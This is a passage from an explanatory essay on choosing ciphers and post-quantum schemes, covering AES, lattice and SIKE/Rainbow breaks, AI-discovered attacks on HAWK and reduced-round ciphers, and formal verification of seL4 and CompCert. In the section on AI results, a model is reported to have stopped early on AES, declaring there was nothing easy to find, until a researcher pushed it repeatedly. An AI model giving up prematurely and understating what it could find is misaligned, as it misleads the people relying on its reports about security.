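The previous standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, came from IBM, whose designers kept some of the reasons for its design secret. According to the Rutgers notes, IBM had privately discovered an attack called differential cryptanalysis and built DES to resist it. Other researchers published the attack only in 1990, so until then DES was stronger than outsiders could tell. But its 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key by trying every possibility.

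For the replacement, NIST asked in 1997 for a cipher with a 128-bit block and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, free to use worldwide. It said it would judge entries first on security, then on speed, memory use and licensing, and then on how simple and adaptable they were. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998. The rival teams did much of the attacking, because each team gained when another's design failed. Cryptographers found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference where its designers presented it.

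In 1999 NIST cut the list to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Cryptanalysts usually attack versions of a cipher with some rounds removed, to gauge the full version's safety margin. By 2000 they could attack seven of Rijndael's ten rounds (for the 128-bit key) but only nine of Serpent's 32. NIST called Serpent's margin high and Rijndael's adequate, but chose Rijndael, mainly because it ran fast on everything from smart cards to servers. Most researchers who gave NIST their opinion at the final conference also favoured it.

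The choice has held up. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published the first single-key attack on full AES that is faster than trying every key. For AES-128 it takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. The attacker also needs the encryptions of about 2⁸⁸ messages they have chosen. At the 10¹⁸ keys a second assumed earlier, the attack would still take about three trillion years.

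### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer would break today's common public-key systems, so in 2016 NIST invited replacements. Submissions came from 25 countries, according to GSMA's *securing the future navigating the global transition to pqc and crypto agility*. NIST had 82 by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. It kept 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020.

In July 2022 NIST chose four post-quantum schemes to standardise. Physics World's *nist publishes first set of finalized post quantum encryption standards* lists them as CRYSTALS-Kyber, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network, and three digital signature schemes, CRYSTALS-Dilithium, FALCON and SPHINCS+. In August 2024 NIST standardised Kyber as ML-KEM, Dilithium as ML-DSA and SPHINCS+ as SLH-DSA. In 2025 it added HQC, a second scheme for agreeing on keys, and said in *HQC Announced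 as a 4th Round Selection* that it expected to publish the final version in about two years.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem, learning with errors (LWE), is easier to describe as algebra. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 16. The secret's owner publishes a random pair, such as (2, 7), along with the result of 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which wraps round to 7. Anyone with two such equations could solve for the secret. To prevent this, the owner adds a small random error to each result, for example publishing 8 instead of 7. With hundreds of unknowns, these errors make every known method of finding the secret too slow to be practical.

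Generic lattices use fresh random numbers in every equation. *Structured* lattices save space by deriving many equations from one row of numbers, shifting it by one place each time. This cuts a block of 65,536 numbers to 256. The smaller size makes ML-KEM practical on ordinary websites, but the structure also gives an attacker a pattern to try to exploit.

### What a proof of security adds

A new scheme usually comes with a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. A signature scheme that Leslie Lamport described in 1979 shows how a reduction works. It needs only a one-way function *f*, and its simplest version signs a single bit.

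1. Alice picks two random secrets, *x*₀ and *x*₁. She publishes *y*₀ = *f*(*x*₀) and *y*₁ = *f*(*x*₁).
2. To sign the bit 0 she reveals *x*₀, and to sign 1 she reveals *x*₁.
3. Anyone can check the signature by applying *f* to the revealed number and comparing the result with the published one.

Suppose a forger exists who sees Alice's signature on one bit and can then, with probability *ε*, forge a signature on the other. We can use that forger to invert *f*:

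1. Somebody hands us *y* = *f*(*x*) and challenges us to find *x* or another input that gives *y*.
2. We toss a coin to choose a slot, 0 or 1, and put *y* there as half of a public key. We fill the other slot honestly, from a secret we picked ourselves.
3. The forger asks for a signature on one bit. If it is the bit whose slot holds *y*, we can't answer and give up. Otherwise we reveal our own secret.
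4. The forger now forges the other bit, which means producing an input that *f* turns into *y*. That answers the challenge.

The public key looks exactly like a real one, so the forger can't tell which slot is the trap, and half the time we don't have to give up. We therefore invert *f* with probability *ε*/2. If *f* is one-way, that probability must be tiny, and so must *ε*.

To sign a 256-bit message, Alice uses 256 such pairs. The trap is now one slot out of 512, and the argument gives

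chance of inverting *f* ≥ *ε*/512.

If inverting *f* takes 2¹²⁸ steps, this loss means the proof guarantees only that forgery takes about 2¹¹⁹. Forgery may be as hard as inversion, but the proof doesn't establish it.

The proof assumes that *f* is one-way, which nobody has proved, and that the forger sees only one signature. If Alice signs both a string of zeros and a string of ones with the same key, she reveals every secret in that key. The proof also assumes that her secrets are random and that her computer doesn't leak them. SLH-DSA extends Lamport's idea to many signatures by linking a huge number of such keys together, so its security still depends on little more than the strength of the function.

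Proofs can also be wrong. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 tasks for testing how well AI models attack cryptography, reports that a model found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the 2017 entries. Users should therefore ask who has checked a scheme's proof, as well as which problem the proof relies on.

### SIKE and Rainbow

In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, a key-agreement scheme, to the fourth round of its competition as a possible later standard. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of a 2013 Intel server processor. The attack broke the largest version in under a day, and a later version of their program cut the time for the smallest to about ten minutes. SIKE had been in the competition for nearly five years, and the idea behind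 it dated from 2011.

SIKE uses elliptic curves and maps between them. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them, and the maps respect that rule. Bob's secret is a map made of a long chain of small steps from a public starting curve. He publishes the curve where the chain ends. Finding a chain given only its two end curves still seems hard. But for Alice and Bob to arrive at the same key, Alice also needs to know where Bob's map sends certain points, so he publishes that too.

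Castryck and Decru guessed a small part of the chain and used those extra points to check the guess. The points let them join two curves into a more complicated object. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, this object splits back into two curves if the guess is right. A wrong guess almost never produces a split. The smallest version of SIKE has about 10⁶⁵ possible chains, but an attacker can check each step separately and so needs only a few hundred tests.

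SIKE's security proof assumed that the problem was hard even with the extra points published. The proof was sound, but that assumption was false, and the theorem used to show this was 14 years older than the scheme.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, got even further in the competition. It was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. His attack recovered a key for the smallest version in 53 hours on average. Rainbow had survived for 17 years, including more than four in the competition.

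In that version, the public key is a set of 64 quadratic equations in 100 unknowns. The signer can solve them because she built them from an easier system with two layers and disguised it. The second layer made signatures and keys smaller than in Oil and Vinegar, the older scheme Rainbow was based on, but it also left a hidden 32-dimensional set of solutions. If an attacker picks a random starting value, there is about a 1 in 16 chance that some hidden solution also satisfies 64 linear equations, which the attacker can write down from the public key. Those equations eliminate 64 of the 100 unknowns, and a laptop can solve what is left. If the first value fails, the attacker picks another. Beullens's attack does not work on single-layer Oil and Vinegar.

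In both cases the designers added something to a hard problem to make the scheme usable or efficient, and the attacker exploited the addition without solving the original problem.

### How much failed attack is enough

From 1790 the London locksmith Joseph Bramah displayed a padlock in his shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. It stayed shut until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. The lock's sixty years unpicked were mainly evidence that few people with Hobbs's skill had tried.

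A standard piece of probability, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little time proves by itself. Assume that a scheme has a fixed chance of falling each year, and that before any evidence arrives every value of that chance is equally likely. Then, after *n* years without a break, the chance that it lasts another *m* is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

SIKE's basic idea had lasted 11 years, so the rule gives it a 71% chance of lasting five more. AES, whose design appeared in 1998, gets only a 59% chance of lasting another 20 years. Almost any cryptographer would call that much too low, because the rule uses only a scheme's age and leaves out everything else people know about the attacks.

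The most informative of those other things is how attacks have progressed, because a scheme whose security margin keeps shrinking deserves less trust than its age suggests. In 2000 the best attacks on AES-128 reached seven rounds. In 2026 the best attacks that clearly beat exhaustive search still reach seven, although they need far fewer resources. By contrast, Beullens had already published a better attack on Rainbow in 2020, and NIST had noted that the scheme's security needed more study.

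The number of serious attackers matters too. A competition with 69 entries divides their attention, and few mathematicians knew enough about both elliptic curves and Kani's theorem to find the flaw in SIKE. Promotion to a later round is weak evidence that a scheme is secure, and a poor substitute for that attention. Daniel J. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, found that almost half of the 2017 entries had since turned out to be weaker than NIST's minimum in at least one proposed version. Of those still standing at the end of the first round, a quarter failed later, and of those NIST picked for the second round, over a third did. These figures don't show that NIST chose badly, because it favoured efficient schemes with active communities, which may have drawn more attacks to its picks.

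A claim to have broken a scheme needs as much scepticism as a claim that it is secure. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a nine-step quantum algorithm that would have solved some versions of LWE quickly. It did not cover the versions that ML-KEM uses, but it called into question the reason for trusting lattices at all. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the last step, and Chen, who could not repair it, withdrew the main claim. A defender who abandoned lattices that week would have done so because of a faulty result. The episode adds a little confidence in lattices because an expert's serious attempt with new techniques failed, but those techniques may still contribute to a working attack.

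### What AI has broken so far

Until 2026, nearly all attacks on these schemes came from a small number of human specialists. In July of that year, the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. NIST had opened a further competition for signatures in 2022, and according to Quantum XChange's *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?*, HAWK was one of nine candidates that had reached the third round.

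HAWK had passed two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The researcher guiding the model was not a lattice specialist. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice of a kind that earlier work had proved would help an attacker.

| Version of HAWK | Steps before | Steps after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a challenge for cryptanalysts) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million |
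| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8.1 × 10³¹ |

The figures for the two full-size versions come from GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*. Nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ steps, so the attack is practical only against HAWK-256. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* gives the time for that version as 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, but in these figures the exponent falls by 28% to 41%. Doubling the key size would restore the security margin, but small size was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

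Anthropic's other results concern ciphers with rounds removed:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 200 to 800 times as much work | About 2⁸⁹ steps, with 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 | 2⁸⁶ steps, with 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical to run |

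None of these attacks works on the full cipher. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the AES result a small advance on work published in 2013. He thinks the HAWK result is important because it needed no new mathematics. The tools were already in the literature, but nobody had applied them thoroughly.

Green argues that AI threatens public-key schemes more than ciphers such as AES. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, as long as the recipient can run it backwards with the key, but a public-key scheme needs an orderly mathematical structure with a trapdoor. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and he thinks there have never been enough specialists to examine even the old ones properly. The failures so far fit his argument, since SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK are all public-key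 schemes and each was broken through an overlooked piece of structure.

The record of full-strength ciphers and hash functions is better, though not perfect. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives RC4, designed in 1987, as the last cipher to suffer a catastrophic break, and SHA-1, from 1995, as the last such hash function. Newer and less studied designs are more exposed. The AI models tested for *CryptanalysisBench* also produced a new attack that recovers the key of SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and detects tampering. The security company Aviatrix says five models broke between 65% and 86% of the benchmark's schemes with known practical breaks. Attacks on those schemes had already been published, so this rate is weak evidence of how the models would do against an unbroken one.

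A failed search by an AI model is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, the model stopped early and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. It found the improved attack only after a researcher told it several times to look for something new and difficult. During the HAWK work, one copy of the model rejected the idea that a second copy turned into the attack. If Anthropic had stopped after the first attempt, both schemes would have looked a little safer than they were.

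Checking a successful attack can also be slow. Anyone can check the HAWK-256 attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack takes 2⁸⁹ steps, which is too many to run. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack was correct, although the model had found it in a week.

### When a faster method is still too slow

Two results from late 2026 concerned more than individual schemes. On 26 October OpenAI published what it called a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the work needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. OpenAI's algorithm is *subexponential*, meaning that the work still grows enormously, but more slowly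 than any exponential. Anthropic published its own disproof hours later, and Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that both companies date their models' discovery to 16 October.

Software has checked a version of OpenAI's proof line by line. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this version covers a slightly weaker result, which would still be enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, and that the proof does not settle P versus NP. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says that Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds appeared earlier, would help lead an independent review. He co-proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

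Even if the proof is correct, it does not break encryption, because the hypothesis is about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, while a cipher depends on typical cases of a different problem. Encryption can also survive a subexponential attack. People have known subexponential methods of factoring for decades and have responded by using longer RSA keys. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), a faster method for 3-SAT would also speed up many other standard problems but not, as far as anyone can see, several that require every part of the solution to be connected.

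The second result was closer to schemes in use. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, again from an unreleased model. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, far more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the algorithm the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it needs vastly more computation than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions this way.

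A method can be much better in theory and useless in practice. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps and the new one takes 2^(100(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes about 2⁷⁷ steps and the new one 2⁶⁴⁰⁰. The new attack is faster only when *n* is above about 90,000.

ML-KEM has a further protection against this particular algorithm. The speed-up comes as each structured block grows, but CIRG points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, keeping each one at size 256. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), a cryptographer at the security firm Trail of Bits, advises current users to do nothing for now and considers a rushed change more likely than the attack to expose data.

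These results should somewhat lower confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a software executive's dismissal of the papers, but also reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon and does not know whether improvements will reach practical sizes. The evidence mostly supports confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream schemes of that kind, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. However, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives subexponential methods for enlarged relatives of all seven lattice schemes in NIST's third round, including the unstructured one. The methods exploit the small secrets and errors that make the schemes efficient, but they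 too concern sizes that grow without limit.

The October and November results change very little for AES, because it has a fixed size and doesn't use a lattice. They matter more for any hardness assumption that people trust mainly because of its age. Researchers had failed to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years before two companies' models apparently did it on the same day. Years of human failure before 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of hardness than they used to seem, and failed attempts with strong AI models should count for more. Those attempts are only useful as evidence if somebody reports them, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

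### Criteria for choosing

The evidence supports a few working rules, roughly in order of importance.

- **Use a secret-key cipher if both ends can share a key.** It needs the weakest assumptions, and AES has the longest record of serious attack.
- **Prefer less structure, if you can afford the size.** Every extra feature that makes a scheme smaller or faster is also something for an attacker to exploit.
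- **Look at the direction of attacks.** Repeated improvements against a scheme are a warning even when none of them is practical.
- **Buy more margin than you need.** CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support.
- **Read what the proof assumes.** The problem in the proof may be easier than the famous one it resembles, as it was for SIKE.
- **Choose something that other people have built and tested.** By March 2026, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, its validation programme had approved 91 implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA.

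The second rule has a price that varies a lot with the job. The sizes below are for the smallest version of each scheme.

| Scheme | Purpose | Relies on | Public key (bytes) | Data sent each time (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on a key | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC | Agreeing on a key | Error-correcting codes | About 2,200 | About 4,400 |
| FrodoKEM | Agreeing on a key | Unstructured lattices | About 9,600 | About 9,700 |
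| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

A company that signs a software update once a month will not notice an extra 5,000 bytes, so it has little reason to accept the extra assumptions behind ML-DSA. A busy website that agrees on a new key with every visitor has a much better reason to use ML-KEM.

A defender who doesn't trust any single scheme enough can combine two in a *hybrid*. To agree on a key, the parties run both schemes and hash the two resulting secrets together to produce the key. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets still can't compute the key. For signatures, the recipient accepts a message only if both signatures are valid. CIRG recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Anthropic does too.

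Combining two schemes insures against one of them being broken. It doesn't multiply the attacker's work as a longer key does, since the attacker can break the schemes one after the other. Suppose each scheme has a 10% chance of failing over the life of the secret. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a discovery that would break both at once, the chance rises to about 3.5%. The risk of such a discovery should be much lower for ML-KEM and HQC than for two schemes that are both built on structured lattices.

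The common hybrid today pairs ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve scheme. It protects against someone finding an attack on ML-KEM that runs on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve scheme, and security would then depend on ML-KEM alone. A hybrid also requires more code, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. The firm with the backups needs neither scheme. It doesn't have to share a key with anyone else, so AES with a 256-bit key is enough.

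## Proving that software meets its specification

The firm's choice of AES determines what its backup program should compute, but the program may do something else. Because of a programmer's mistake, it could write the key into the backup file, where the storage company could read it, however strong the cipher is. Testing finds many such mistakes but can't show that none are left, because a tester tries only some of the possible inputs.

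Formal verification covers all of them. Somebody writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A program called a *proof checker* confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

### A proof about one line of code

Suppose a program has an array called `buf` with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. One line stores the value *v* in slot *i*:

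`if (i < 8) buf[i] = v;`

The check is there to prevent a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside an array and changes whatever the computer keeps next to it. Attackers have used such errors for decades to take over machines. Here *i* can be any 32-bit whole number, positive or negative, and the specification has two parts:

1. If *i* is between 0 and 7, slot *i* ends up holding *v* and nothing else in memory changes.
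2. For any other *i*, nothing in memory changes.

The proof goes through the possible values of *i*. If *i* is 8 or more, the check fails and the program does nothing, as part 2 requires. If *i* is between 0 and 7, the program writes to the right slot. But if *i* is −1, the check passes because −1 is less than 8, and the program writes to the memory just before the array. The proof can't be completed, and the case where it fails shows an attacker which number to send. Changing the check to `0 <= i && i < 8` repairs both the program and the proof.

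A tester who tried every slot from 0 to 100 would have missed this. If *i* and *v* are 32 bits each, they have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which is far too many to test, but the proof needs only three cases. The completed proof shows that no values of *i* and *v* make this line write outside the array. It doesn't show whether the programmer asked for the right number of slots, so it wouldn't help if the array should have had nine.

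Larger programs need *invariants*, statements that are true at the start and that every operation keeps true. Suppose the program always writes to the next free slot and stores that slot's number in *n*. If "*n* is never negative" is an invariant, the original short check is safe. But every line that changes *n* has to preserve the invariant, so a mistake anywhere in the program can break the proof.

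### Why finding a proof costs more than checking it

Checking a proof takes time roughly in proportion to its length. Finding one means choosing the invariants and then the steps, and a wrong choice may not show until much later. With 20 possible moves at each of 50 steps, there are about 10⁶⁵ sequences. Experts and software tools rule out most of them quickly, but no method works for every program.

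The defender has the harder problem here, as in sensor placement. But an attacker who reads a finished proof, unlike one who sees the sensor layout, learns only that the attacks it excludes are impossible. This is a stronger guarantee than AES offers, since a clever shortcut might still break AES. The attacker has to look for a flaw in something the proof leaves out or assumes works, such as the processor. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and verification is mostly a way of making it smaller.

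Proofs are also easy to share. People who use a verified program don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because they can run the checker themselves.

### seL4

An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls everything else. A *microkernel* keeps only the functions that need such control, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Their microkernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions.

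They described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the top level, for example, the kernel can share the processor by picking any program that is ready to run, or none. At the middle level, it must pick programs in order of priority, and those of equal priority take turns. The bottom level is the C code. They then proved that each level does only what the level above allows. Further proofs about the kernel can usually start from the top level, which is far simpler than the C.

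The proof holds no matter what the programs running on the kernel do, even if a hostile programmer wrote them. Exploitability in poker is similarly measured against the best possible opponent.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the top-level specification | About 0.3 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | About 9 |
| Proving this kernel correct | 11 |

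The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that would have cost $5 million, the same as 25 rounds of patching in the earlier break-even model. Klein and colleagues thought a team repeating the work on a new kernel would need only eight person-years, including the time to write the kernel.

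They also compared the cost with that of conventional high-grade security certification, which they priced at $10,000 a line, or $87 million for a program this size. The group's statistics page gives $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. The two figures can't both be right, but verification looks cheaper than either, and certification does not prove that the code is correct.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one case, the hardware used the number 255 to signal "no interrupt", but one line of code tested for zero.

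The team made the kernel easier to verify by leaving out awkward features of C and by handling interruptions only at a few chosen points. These choices seem to have slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned rival, though the fast message-passing code had not yet been verified. An attempt in the 1970s to verify a different kernel had made that kernel about ten times slower.

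### What happens when the program changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, so changing the program means repairing the proof. Klein and colleagues found that the effort this took depended much more on how many invariants a change disturbed than on how much code it added. They designed and wrote one new kernel operation in a day and repaired the proof in under a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and took about a person-year to re-verify.

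Verification therefore removes the recurring cost of fixing programming errors in the verified code, but the owner still pays when the program has to do something new. That is a good bargain for a kernel, which can stay much the same for years, but a poor one for a shopping site that changes every week.

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's length. By that rule, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Dividing it into ten independent parts would reduce the total to 110, but a kernel's functions depend on each other too much for that. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

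### What seL4's proofs cover now

The proofs have grown to well over a million lines. In 2009 the team had to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into the processor's instructions. The team has since built a tool that proves, for particular versions of the kernel, that the compiler's output matches the C code. The table combines Heiser's account with seL4's *Verified Configurations* and later announcements.

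| Claim | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The C code does what the specification says | Proved for one type of processor | Proved for several |
| The compiled program matches the C code | Assumed | Proved for some versions |
| A program can't read or change another's data without permission | Proved only for a simplified model | Proved for the code of some versions |
| The start-up code works | Assumed | Assumed |
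| The kernel is correct when running on several processor cores | Not covered | In progress |
| Programs can't leak secrets through timing | Not covered | Not covered |

For 64-bit Arm processors, the type in most phones, the seL4 project has completed the proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets without permission. Barry (2026), of the verification company Proofcraft, described the work in September. Heiser expects a proof in 2027 for the version with better real-time controls. Buyers have to check which version they are getting, because seL4 slides from 2024 showed only 18 of 32 configurations as verified.

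According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a case since 2009 in which the verified code departed from its specification. The project is judging its own work, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone who found such a case could show it. People did find defects in the parts without proofs, including the multi-core version, the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware, and this contrast is more persuasive evidence. Mostly the same programmers worked on the verified and unverified parts, and people used both for years, so the difference is hard to attribute to care or luck.

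### Attacking a helicopter from inside

Verifying all the software on an aircraft was too expensive, so the US defence research agency DARPA tried verifying only the parts that isolate the others from one another. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) was to last four years at an estimated cost of $60 million, according to Security Affairs' *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*. The main test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

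In 2013 a team of professional attackers, the Red Team, broke into the original helicopter and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. All the software on its mission computer ran together on Linux, so a flaw in any of it could expose the rest.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, explains how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it:

1. They put the existing software, including Linux, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4.
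2. They split it into several parts and allowed only the communication each part needed.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, including the radio link's cryptography, to run directly on seL4.
4. They left the camera software on Linux, where they expected it to have flaws, and made the mission software check whatever it received from the camera.

After that, a hacked camera could send false pictures, but it couldn't reach the encryption keys or give orders to the flight computer.

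DARPA's *HACMS* says the Red Team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The attackers, who had all the code and documentation, were then given full control of the camera's virtual machine but could not break out of it, first on the ground and later in flight with pilots aboard. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to attack the quadcopter, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

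Six weeks without a break-in is a short record, even against a skilled team. Giving the attackers the camera was a better test, because the defence was supposed to hold after that kind of failure. The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because the engineers divided the software, rewrote much of it and put a verified kernel underneath all at once. Carefully divided software on an unverified kernel might also have lasted six weeks.

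DARPA says its researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but much of that code was not verified as thoroughly as seL4. Several important parts of the helicopter's software were written in Ivory, a language that prevents crashes and memory errors but doesn't show that the program does the right thing. The networking code was ordinary C. The seL4 team's article also says that the last step in the argument, from the proofs about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft, was still informal.

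### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code has none. According to *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the main difficulty is that almost all compilers also try to make the program faster by rearranging it without changing what it does.

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source does. In 2009 its main author, Xavier Leroy, estimated that the work had taken about three person-years. The proof covers every source program, so CompCert's users don't need a new one each time they compile something, whereas seL4's developers do because they use an ordinary compiler.

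Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. Slides by Blazy (2023) quote them as saying that 25 of the bugs in GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, were serious enough to hold up a release.

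CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code. Regehr, a co-author of the study, later wrote that they had found some problems in CompCert along the way, so the clean result applies to a version in which the developers had already fixed them.

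One of the problems shows that a proof about software can depend on an accurate description of the hardware. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes it in his essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that sets aside memory for a function stores the amount in 16 bits, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432. Its mathematical description of the processor set no limit on that number, so the proof was valid only for a processor without the limit. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject any number that was too big.

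Errors of this kind have continued to turn up in parts of CompCert that the proof does not cover. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists the places where CompCert could still go wrong, including its descriptions of C and of the processor and the way it calls on outside algorithms. Buterin mentions a version for another processor that printed the instruction "and" where it should have printed its opposite, "nand". In 2023, the CompCert team fixed minor faults in the unverified part that reads C.

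Csmith's failure to break the newest version is better evidence than most failed attacks, because the same tool had found faults in every other compiler. But the evidence covers only random programs, and an attacker who knew about the 16-bit limit could have written a program that exceeded it on purpose.

### Cryptographic code

Arithmetic on large numbers is a good candidate for verification because it is easy to specify but small mistakes are easy to make. Buterin's essay includes code from an Ethereum project that adds two 256-bit numbers on a processor that handles 64 bits at a time. The one-line specification is that the result equals *a* + *b*, keeping only the last 256 bits. The program takes 30 instructions, 13 of them for carrying between the four 64-bit pieces.

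The danger is easier to see with decimal digits. To add 47 and 55, a program adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 4 and 5 to get 9, and adds the carried 1 to get 10, which produces another carry. A program that checked for a carry only after adding 4 and 5 would find none and give 2 instead of 102.

With 64-bit pieces, forgetting the second check gives a wrong answer only when two pieces add up to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1 and a carry arrives from the piece before. That happens about once in 2⁶⁴ random additions, so random testing would almost certainly never find the error. An attacker who has read the code can simply choose such numbers. In a proof, the missing check leaves a case that doesn't work, as −1 was for the array.

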